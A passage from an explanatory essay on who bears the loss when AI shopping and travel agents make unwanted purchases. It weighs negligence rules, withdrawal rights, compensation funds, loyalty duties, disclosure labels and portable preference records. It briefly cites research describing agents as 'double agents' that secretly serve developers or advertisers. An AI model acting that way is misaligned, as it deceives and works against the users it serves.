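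A negligence rule would avoid some of these problems. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. An agent that buys the nonreturnable coat without asking would fail this test, because a $5 question would have prevented an expected loss of $25. If 70% of travellers on the Melbourne route would pay $30 to avoid each hour of layover, buying flight C without asking has an expected loss of $728, so the provider should pay.

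The result is different when the preference is unusual. Suppose one traveller in a thousand would gain $300 from a stop in Los Angeles because they have a sister there. Asking everyone would cost $5 per traveller and gain an average of 30 cents, so a provider that didn't ask was not careless, and the traveller bears the loss. A court would have to estimate these probabilities itself, since a provider could otherwise escape liability because its agent was overconfident. Providers hold most of the data needed for those estimates, and few people would sue over a purchase as small as a coat.

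Sellers are least responsible for the mistake, but they can sometimes undo it most cheaply. If the shop can resell a returned $300 coat for $280, a return costs the shop and the user $35 together, including $15 for postage. Without a return, the user loses $250. This difference is a good argument for extending something like the EU's withdrawal right to agent purchases in countries that lack one. It also supports a short cancellation period for flights booked weeks ahead, when an airline can usually still resell the seat, but not for flights booked on the day. Shops would recover the cost through higher prices, and would be right to object if agents ordered five coats intending to return four.

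Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* discusses another possibility, requiring companies that deploy certain high-risk AI systems to buy insurance or pay into a compensation fund. That would ensure that money is available after a serious harm, such as an emptied bank account. But if an agent bought the wrong coat, somebody would still have to decide whether the user really disliked it, which could easily cost more than the coat.

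### Loyalty, disclosure and portable records

Other proposals aim to change how agents behave instead of dividing the loss afterwards. A duty of loyalty would require a provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe the problem this duty would address, which is that an agent may be a "double agent" that also serves "shadow principals", such as its developer or advertisers, without the user knowing.

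The traveller's agent served nobody else, so its provider would not have broken this duty of loyalty. Human agents also owe their clients a duty of care, which is closer to what went wrong here. Still, a loyalty rule could help in disputes. If a provider earns a fee on every completed booking, a user can't tell whether its agent skipped a question by mistake or because asking questions loses sales. If the provider had to prove it had no such motive, it would at least have to keep records of how its agent chose.

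In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose "algorithmic nutrition labels". The labels would list which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs recommendations, and independent auditors would check them. A label reading "ranks by fare only" might have alerted a careful traveller, but someone who never thought about layovers is unlikely to notice that they are missing from the label.

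The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* are broader. They cover the design of digital assistants, their supply to consumers, the contracts that assistants make and suppliers' liability to third parties. A business's obligations depend on its size. The institute, a non-profit that drafts proposals for European law, completed the principles and rules in 2025, but they are not binding unless lawmakers adopt them. The rules on design and supply matter most for flight C because they concern the relationship between user and provider, which UNCITRAL left out.

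The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may offer an opportunity to address this. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the proposal. The debate centres on topics such as subscriptions, addictive design and personalisation, which mostly concern businesses that exploit consumers.

Portable preference records would let users take what one agent has learned about them to another. Bartholomew and Becher want regulators to require this so that people can leave a provider that no longer serves them well, and the CMA's report gives a similar reason. EU data protection law already gives people a right to move data they have provided. Regulators take this to include purchase history but not conclusions a company has drawn, such as "dislikes changing planes", though those may be the most useful part of an agent's record.

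A portable purchase history could have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard if it listed the first, but it could also carry an outdated preference to every new agent. Bartholomew and Becher themselves worry that agents trained on past shopping will freeze people's identities, and they want every agent to have an off button for purchases with personal or political meaning. A portable record would have helped the traveller only if an earlier trip had involved a choice between a long layover and a higher fare.
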